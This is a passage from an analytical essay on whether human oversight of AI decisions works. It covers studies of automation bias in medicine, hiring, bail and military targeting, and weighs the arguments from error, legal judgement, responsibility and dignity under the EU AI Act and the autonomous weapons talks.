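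The 2024 analysis mostly covered older prediction software. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). In decision tasks, the AI alone was significantly better than people alone, so these tasks tend to resemble the hotel review task more than the bird task.

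The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular welfare office.

Both analyses suggest giving the person a different role. In most of the older decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's was usually final. Only three experiments divided the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of the work, although other features of those experiments might explain this. For a benefit claim, the software could compare records while the case handler phones the claimant to ask who lives with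 her. Article 14 permits this division but does little to encourage it, because the five abilities it lists all describe a person who watches or corrects the machine.

### When the advice is wrong

Some researchers plant mistakes in a machine's output to see how people respond, because averages don't show this. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists judged about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 45% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged most of the cases with wrong suggestions.

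Training in AI may not solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. The sample was small, and the doctors couldn't question or examine a patient as they could in practice. But they had been taught far more about AI than most employers will teach a recruiter.

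Better software can also make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. Employers should not buy worse software for this reason, but a recruiter who has seen 300 sound rankings in a row probably needs some other incentive to read the next CV carefully.

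### Hiring and lending

The most direct test of the AI Act's approach to discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier either done a timed addition task, which stood in for a job, or decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

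The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. 460 decided without AI, 474 had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. Everyone with AI saw how their system had graded each characteristic. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair system, this preference disappeared but bias over nationality remained. The generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination.

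Although the AI's bias affected their decisions, these people ignored much of its useful advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as distrust of algorithms, combined with a tendency to overrule them in favour of one's own preferences.

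A warning about discrimination did not prevent it here, which counts against relying on a notice to meet the Act's clause on automation bias. But every user of the generic system got the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have discriminated more without it. The overseers were also at a disadvantage, because they saw only the same few facts about each applicant that the generic system had used, and could not telephone a referee or read a cover letter.

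In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said that in their real jobs they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where their own view of fairness differed. They also wanted to know when to overrule the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well.

In a more recent experiment, people followed AI advice much more often. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to reject the advice, which may explain part of the difference from the Commission's experiment. Real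 shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, so a biased tool could do a lot of damage there unnoticed.

People's existing beliefs matter too. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to judge teachers using a prediction of their performance and evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, however, they were more willing to accept a low prediction for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

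*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a similar result among Dutch police officers who used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who behave this way can stop a recommendation they find absurd, but they are much less likely to stop one that repeats their own prejudices. A system trained on past police decisions may well produce such recommendations.

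### Judges who overrule bail scores

Real decisions are harder to study than experiments, in which the researchers know the right answer. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. A simple comparison of judges and software would therefore leave out the people they disagreed about.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and judges could overrule it for any reason. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the records of lenient judges to estimate how the people whom strict judges detained would have behaved. They then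 compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They kept the share equal because a judge who simply prefers to release more people is not making worse predictions.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, reports that the judges overruled the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining. On average, their overrides made outcomes worse. Of every 1,000 defendants the judges released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested again than if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

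The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had as much experience as their colleagues and overruled the algorithm about as often, but they made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more defendants after hearing the case of an unrelated person arrested for a violent crime while on release.

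Judges had few chances to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The judge rarely asked the defendant a question, and the prosecutor was almost never there. More of the judges might add something useful if they had more time, but the research did not test this. It covers only one city and measures success by the narrow legal aim of preventing missed court dates and new arrests.

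*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment in each of 1,891 cases. Seeing the assessment made the judge agree with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the number of wrong decisions. Always following the assessment would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, and so would always following a large language model.

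The two findings can be reconciled because the studies evaluated algorithms differently. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so a harsh algorithm could still outperform them if it ranked defendants well. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated each recommendation as given. The Wisconsin assessment was harsher than the judge and recommended cash bail for many people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A court might therefore do well to use an algorithm's ranking but ignore its threshold for detention, though an overseer could not reach that conclusion by reviewing single cases.

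A recommendation can also change a judge's incentives. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge who follows the software is partly protected from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A case handler who accepts a refusal has the same protection, so the person best placed to disagree may also have the most to lose by disagreeing.

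Public pressure doesn't necessarily improve supervisors' decisions. Voters hear about released defendants who commit robberies, but seldom about harmless defendants who spend three months in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

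### Aircraft and people as targets

Military evidence is thinner because armies rarely let outsiders run trials on their crews. In the largest published experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

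Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The finding might concern an army planning a one-day course on new targeting software. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge, so they did not show that a short course causes overconfidence. Their participants also had no training in recognising aircraft, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

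Human supervision did not prevent the American Patriot air-defence system from shooting down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system tracked and classified objects, then recommended or carried out engagements. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

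The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile flying at the battery. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

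The Patriot crew had the formal power not to fire, the same power Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act gives civilian overseers. That power was of little use because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the machine they were supposed to check. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended more operator control over the system. A second confirmation button alone would not have helped the crew recognize that the system had mistaken a Tornado aircraft for a missile.

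Decision-support systems for ground targets have raised the same question more recently. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that reportedly marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said an earlier sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time.

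If both figures are correct, an officer working without a break could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Checking that each target was a man would catch the system's rare mistake of marking a woman, but would miss a man wrongly marked because he shared a name or an old telephone with a fighter.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Officers could have routinely approved targets in 20 seconds despite an order to verify them, so we can't tell from the official rules alone what they did. Time-stamped records of each approval would be better evidence than the rules or anonymous interviews.

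### Green's case against oversight policies

In 2022, before most of these results were available, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some protected officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Based on the earlier evidence, Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them.

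He thought the policies were worse than useless, because they can legitimise flawed tools. Suppose a city wants to use unreliable fraud software. If the council objects to the error rate, the city can reply that a case handler reviews every flag. The council then approves the software because of a safeguard that does not work, and more people are falsely accused than if nobody had promised a review. The promise also makes it easier to blame the case handler.

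Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. A public body would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the software was used. The AI Act's impact assessment does not require evidence that the oversight works.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux replied that institutions can plan for fallible overseers, much as democracies plan for fallible politicians. He proposes, among other principles, that overseers give reasons, serve limited terms and decide in groups. Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but does not share his pessimism. His proposal is plausible, but it needs testing as much as the policies he wants to improve.

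Later evidence supports Green's view of typical supervisors and Laux's view of the best ones. Human review can work, as the judges who outperformed the bail algorithm show, but giving every judge the same discretion made decisions worse overall. In Wisconsin, however, the assessment on its own would have done worse than the judge it advised.

The effect of human oversight also depends on what a public body would do if the law did not offer it as a safeguard. If the city would then drop the fraud software, Green is right that the safeguard does harm. If it would run the software with no review at all, even a mediocre case handler may help some claimants, particularly those who call with a fact the software lacked. The answer probably differs between cities, which is a good reason to demand evidence before approval instead of presuming that oversight generally helps or harms.

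### Time, information, authority and feedback

The studies suggest several conditions under which supervisors do better, though researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

**Time** is the condition mentioned most in reports from the field. The Patriot crew had a minute and the officer had 20 seconds, but neither case isolates the effect of time. Laux and Ruschemeier count workload and tiredness among the causes of automation bias. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, came closer to a direct test. It used designs that made people wait for the AI's advice, request it or decide for themselves first, and these reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer that asks its recruiters which screen they prefer may choose one that does less to reduce overreliance.

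The AI Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. Langer and colleagues say a compliance checklist could include maximum durations for oversight work. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it also sets no minimum time.

**Independent information** has the best support. It distinguished the successful judges from the others, and the Patriot crew lacked it. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information. The AI Act is weak here because Articles 13 and 14 entitle the overseer to information about the system, but not to information about the applicant that the system lacked. A welfare office could comply with both articles and still forbid its case handlers to phone claimants.

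**Authority to refuse** is the condition the Act secures most clearly, but legal authority may not be enough. The professionals in the Commission's experiment put their employer's interests first, and the Kentucky judges seem to have preferred decisions they could defend by citing the software. The Act doesn't protect a recruiter whose manager complains that she overrules the ranking too often.

The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for feedback, and it makes sense that people cannot learn when to distrust a machine if nobody tells them how their decisions turned out. Still, their request is weaker evidence than a trial of feedback would be. Feedback can also mislead, because an employer learns how the people it hired perform but not which rejected applicants would have done well. A recruiter would therefore get much better information about bad hires than about mistaken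 rejections.

| Condition | What the AI Act secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Necessary support for overseers (Article 26) | Minimum time or maximum caseload |
| Independent information | Information about the system (Articles 13 and 14) | Access to facts that the system lacked |
| Authority to refuse | Power to override (Article 14) and authority to use it (Article 26) | Protection from pressure to agree |
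| Feedback | Logs and monitoring (Articles 12 and 26) | Telling overseers which decisions were wrong |
| Skill relative to the machine | Necessary competence (Article 26) | Comparing the overseer with the system |

The 2026 elements text guarantees none of these conditions for officers who approve targets suggested by decision-support software. The campaigners' proposed treaty could at least require that officers have time to deliberate.

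Skill relative to the machine had the clearest effect in the 2024 analysis, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to measure it. A welfare office could do so fairly cheaply. Each month, it could ask a case handler to decide 100 files without seeing the software's results, and have a senior colleague work out the correct answers with the claimants' help. If the handler got 90 right and the software 75, her review would probably improve its decisions. If the software did better than she did, the office should instead have her look for relevant information that was unavailable to the software, and stop asking her to reconsider its scores.

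## Preventing error, keeping the law and fixing responsibility

A welfare office might find that its software decides claims better than any of its case handlers. Whether the office may then stop human review of the decisions depends on why the law requires it. The reasons differ between the AI Act, the AI convention and the weapons drafts.

### The reasons in the texts

In the European Commission's current text of the AI Act, the single aim of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Better together?*, by the KU Leuven legal researchers Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), points out that scholars often defend oversight as a protection of human autonomy, but that the Act does not state this aim. By contrast, Recital 61, on courts, allows AI to support judges but says the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", however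 accurate the software is.

The AI convention aims to make the use of AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This gives states reasons to act that have little to do with accuracy. Under Article 5, for example, they must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine the separation of powers or judicial independence. A justice ministry that made judges follow a sentencing program it could adjust would threaten both, even if the program made few mistakes.

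The weapons drafts deal mainly with law and responsibility. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for human judgement and control to ensure that weapons comply with international law. It also stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", an idea already in the 2019 guiding principles. A delegation still supported this clause at the final session in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft also addresses error by recommending training and understandable interfaces, partly to reduce the risk of unintended attacks.

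### Do people catch the machine's errors?

The argument from error can be set out as follows:

1. Machines make mistakes that seriously harm people.
2. A competent overseer would correct enough of these mistakes, and make few enough of her own, to reduce the total harm.
3. No other affordable measure would reduce it as much.
4. Therefore, a person should oversee the machine.

A short calculation shows when an overseer reduces the number of errors. Let *m* be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of sound results that she wrongly changes. She helps if *m* × *c* is greater than (1 − *m*) × *f*, which is the same as

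*m* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

The recruiters in the earlier hypothetical test corrected 60% of the bad rankings and spoiled 10% of the sound ones. They would therefore reduce errors only if the tool got more than 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%, of its rankings wrong. If the tool got only 1% wrong, recruiters who still caught 60% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than about 0.6% of the sound rankings to reduce errors.

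Some errors do more harm than others, so counting them is not enough. Suppose case handlers review only the software's refusals, 5% of which are wrong, and perform as well as the recruiters in the earlier example. They would correct 30 wrongful refusals for every 95 correct ones they overturn, approving payments that the office should not make. The review would still reduce harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.2 times (95 / 30) as bad as a wrongful payment, which is plausible where a family could lose its home after a refusal.

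A machine that makes fewer errors than people may therefore still need an overseer, but the argument from error gives no permanent reason to have one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, because fear and anger would not affect them. If he is right, and having officers approve each attack makes the results worse, the argument from error would count against having them do so.

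Competent human oversight is also sometimes impossible. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) discusses a program for detecting lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, because an area with enough experts would not need it. Matthias thought supervision was also impossible where the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast, as with a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

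Corrêa and colleagues see a contradiction in giving machines tasks they do better than people and then asking people to check the machines' work. They also note that other software can oversee these systems, for example in electricity distribution, where there is far more data than people can handle. If preventing error were the only reason for oversight, the overseer could be a second program if it caught more mistakes than a person, but Article 26 of the Act rules this out.

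The best argument for human oversight is that the overseer may have information the machine lacks. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong, learns that he is caring for his siblings, and extends his deadlines. They call this empathy and treat it as a separate reason for oversight. Much of the benefit comes from asking the question and having the power to change the deadlines, so a teacher who could only accept or reject an automated grade would help him much less.

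Bias correction also depends on local knowledge. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act's human oversight rules are partly meant to prevent discrimination, because the fundamental rights they protect include equal treatment. But the provider chooses most of the oversight measures before it knows where the system will be used. Suppose a provider's ranking tool has a dashboard that compares men with women, and a hospital uses the tool to hire nurses, many of whom trained abroad. The hospital knows it should also compare nurses by country of training, but the dashboard may not allow this. The Act lets the provider learn about such problems through monitoring after the sale. Corrêa and colleagues want the provider and the organisation using the system to cooperate before first use, which the Act does not require.

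### Can only a person make some legal judgements?

A different argument starts from what the law requires before someone acts:

1. The law requires certain judgements before an act, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.
2. Only a person can make these judgements.
3. Therefore, a person must make them before the act.

The claim that only people can assess proportionality depends on what "can" means. If it refers to ability, the claim holds only as long as software lacks that ability. Suppose a panel of military lawyers assesses 500 attack plans and any two of the lawyers agree on 80% of them. If a program agreed with each lawyer just as often, it would be hard to maintain that only people are able to assess proportionality. A critic could reply that the program only predicts what lawyers will conclude and does no weighing itself, so it might fail on an attack unlike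 any in its training data. But that is a reason to test the program on unfamiliar attacks, and it might pass those tests too.

"Can" may also refer to whom the law addresses. The December draft states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Additional Protocol I similarly addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This version of the argument is more durable because better software would not change whom the law addresses.

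It also supports the weaker conclusion that a commander must understand enough to defend her decision, but does not need to do every step of the reasoning herself. Tax law addresses the taxpayer, but she may use software to calculate what she owes, provided that she answers for the return. A commander could likewise rely on a program's estimate of civilian harm. But if she does not know how often the program is wrong or what it leaves out, she has merely passed on its answer, and it is doubtful that she has made the judgement the law requires of her.

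The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a column of refugees enters the valley while the drone is out of contact, nobody will know that the attack should be cancelled. The better view is that the commander had to consider this risk before launch. Otherwise, an army could claim it had no duty to cancel because it didn't know about the refugees, and could reduce its duties by cutting its own radio links.

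A few hours before the expert group adopted the 2026 elements text, its chair drew a related distinction between a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers themselves have identified, and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses, according to the United Nations transcript. A weapon that chooses within a class remains an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. The distinction also makes sense for legal judgement, because a commander who has identified a particular column of tanks can assess what is around it, but she can't do that for every tank that might drive through the valley in the next hour.

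The argument from legal judgement applies to only some of the questions in civilian decisions. Deciding whether a claimant's income is above the limit is mostly a matter of fact and arithmetic, while deciding whether a refusal would cause her "undue hardship", if the law has such an exception, takes more judgement. Where the law requires human review, the reviewer also needs standards to apply. In a 2022 judgment on the screening of air passengers' data, the EU's Court of Justice required member states to give clear and precise rules to the staff who review automated matches. Without such rules, two officers could treat the same passenger differently, and neither could show that the decision was lawful.

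### Does someone have to be answerable?

The argument from responsibility applies even to a machine that makes few mistakes and applies the law well:

1. If a decision wrongly harms someone, a person should have to answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for it.
3. A person can fairly answer for it only if she had enough knowledge and control.
4. Therefore, a person must have enough knowledge of the machine's decisions, and control over them, to answer for them.

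Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued at the March session of the weapons talks that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Without that control, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between the person and the result.

Matthias introduced this idea by starting with how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer describes how a product behaves, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is safe and then drives into a hole. The operator did not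 steer it there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn.

Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and had to adapt its morals and laws to them. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a philosophy paper that shares its title with Article 36's report, draws the opposite conclusion for weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

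- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If it has learned from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** accepted a risk, as she does when she fires artillery shells that may land off target. But Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame her once the machine really chooses its own targets.
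- **The aircraft** cannot be a proper object of punishment unless it can suffer, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will.

He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control but who are too young to be held responsible for those choices. Using the aircraft would therefore be unfair either to its victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

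Sparrow's argument is about machines with far more autonomy than those of his time. He accepted that existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. His examples included a planned American munition that would search 33 square miles for targets by itself, so the argument probably does not apply to the drone over the valley. If that drone attacks a tractor, it has made the kind of recognition error that its makers can measure and its commander can plan for.

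Many apparent gaps also close once investigators look at earlier decisions. A commander who launches a drone without knowing its error rate is at fault for the launch, even though she did not choose the tractor as the target. An engineer who lets a weapon keep learning in battle, without limiting what it may learn, has also made a choice. The tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven relies on such earlier decisions. Lawmakers can prevent some gaps by keeping learning under human control. In its judgment on passenger data, the Court of Justice prohibited self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review.

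In the remaining cases, everyone took reasonable care and the machine still caused harm. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. The strength of his objection therefore depends on how often no one can be found responsible. If 95 of every 100 wrongful attacks could be traced to someone's carelessness, the other five would resemble ordinary accidents, but his objection would be much stronger if only five could be traced that way.

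Another reply, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer, since she has agreed to take the blame. It would also give her a strong reason to demand good tests before signing. But the victims' families might fairly object that she is being punished for signing, when they wanted to know who had done wrong.

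Compensation is separate from blame and does not always require anyone to be at fault. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so it may owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, without proof of negligence. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program but not an applicant rejected by a biased ranking tool.

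### When the supervisor takes the blame

The opposite danger is that someone is held responsible for a harm they could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

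One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and they suddenly had to do so in an emergency. Corrêa and colleagues cite Elish on the problem of sudden handovers and criticise the AI Act for not considering it.

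A clearer case of unequal blame came in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American investigators found that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. The car had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash without correctly recognising her, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job in which she had to watch a machine for hours and react within seconds. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

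The same could happen to a recruiter or case handler. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so it does not itself allow an authority to fine a recruiter for approving a discriminatory shortlist. But her employer might dismiss her and present the decision as her mistake alone. Corrêa and colleagues call the overseer the last and weakest link in the oversight chain, and warn that the wrong party may be held accountable because legal duties do not match what each party can do. For example, an employer may want recruiters to form their own view before seeing the tool's ranking, but the provider's interface may show the ranking first.

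Elish's argument is compatible with blaming overseers in some cases. A case handler who has an hour for each file, access to the claimant and full authority to disagree should answer for approving an obvious mistake. If she has only 90 seconds per file, the manager who set that limit should answer for most of the mistakes she misses. When a policy requires the case handler's signature but no record of her workload is kept, she is easier to blame than the manager.

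### What each reason implies for design

The three arguments support different arrangements, and a person's approval of each act is not always the best one.

| Arrangement | To prevent error | To make a legal judgement | To fix responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | Useful if the person has time and facts the machine lacks | Needed if the law requires a judgement about the particular case | Works if the person could realistically refuse |
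| Limits set in advance | Useful if people are too slow or may lose contact | Enough if the judgement will hold until the limits expire | Works if the person who sets the limits knows how the machine fails |
| Review afterwards | Useful if someone can undo the harm or prevent a repeat | Too late for a judgement that must come before the act | Can establish who was at fault, but gives nobody control over the act |

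The reasons can also conflict. Suppose the commander can choose between two drones for the valley. Drone A misidentifies 0.1% of civilian vehicles, but nobody knows which ones or why. Drone B misidentifies 1%, and tests show that 95% of its mistakes involve tractors. With 5 civilian vehicles in each of 40 square kilometres, as before, A would attack 0.2 of them on average and B would attack 2. The argument from error favours A, while the argument from responsibility favours B, because a commander who uses B among tractors can fairly be held responsible for the result.

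If she sends B only where there are no tractors, its expected number of wrongful attacks falls to about 0.1, and B becomes the better choice on both grounds. Knowing how a machine fails can therefore be more useful than a lower average error rate, but only if someone can act on that knowledge. If farmers use every road in the valley, the conflict remains. An army that chose A would probably kill fewer civilians but find it harder to explain to a victim's family why the drone attacked.

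The welfare office has an easier choice because it can correct its decisions. If its software makes fewer errors than its case handlers, preventing error is no longer a reason to have them approve every decision. The office would still need an official who chose the software, set its threshold for refusal and can answer for both. It would also need case handlers for claims that depend on hardship and for claimants who complain that the software used incorrect facts.

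## Dignity as a reason for a human decision

Suppose the drone over the valley could recognise enemy soldiers without error. It finds one carrying ammunition to a gun, with no civilians nearby, and kills him. A human pilot could lawfully have done the same, and the commander accepts responsibility for the attack. Many people would still think the commander had wronged the soldier, because no person decided to kill him in particular.

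This objection would still hold if machines became more accurate. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that people who oppose autonomous weapons because the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants have to accept weapons that can. Rosert and Sauer therefore want the case for a ban to put human dignity first.

### From Heyns to Kant

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, made the best-known early statement of the argument in a 2013 report. He assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the law of armed conflict and would save lives on average, then asked whether it might still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, he wrote, no other consideration can justify the weapons, and the objection applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians.

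Heyns's main reason was that a human must make any decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost. A machine can't do this, because it has neither morality nor a life of its own to lose. He also thought that something would be lost even if machines always met the legal minimum, because soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, such as letting a frightened conscript run away, and a machine built only to follow the law would not.

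The passage never uses the word "dignity", but Heyns used it elsewhere. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) recounts that he called armed robots in policing an "affront to human dignity". In a 2017 article he extended the idea to war. On this view, the soldier in the valley becomes an object to destroy, with no chance to appeal to his enemy's humanity. Heyns thought the weapons also compromise the dignity of the people on whose behalf they kill, because those people lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

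In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from the law. He distinguishes the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about life and death from the moral question of whether it should make them. In his view, the principle of distinction requires correctly sorting people into soldiers and civilians, and also requires someone to consider the lives an attack may end. A general may delegate this duty to a colonel, a responsible person whom the general must supervise, but nobody can delegate it to a machine.

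The Kantian version comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Defenders of this version, such as the lawyer Ozlem Ulgen, argue that an autonomous weapon treats its targets as disposable objects. The three versions share roughly these premises:

1. Nobody may deliberately kill a person without first giving weight to that person's life.
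2. Only someone who understands what a death means can give it that weight.
3. A machine does not understand this.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills a person, no human has weighed that person's life.
5. Therefore, whoever uses the weapon wrongs the person it kills, even if he was a lawful target and the weapon worked perfectly.

Better sensors would not affect any of these premises. A machine that really understood the value of a life would undermine the third, so the argument could in principle stop applying for a reason other than accuracy. Asaro avoids this problem because he thinks the law requires a human as a legal agent, whatever moral abilities a machine may have.

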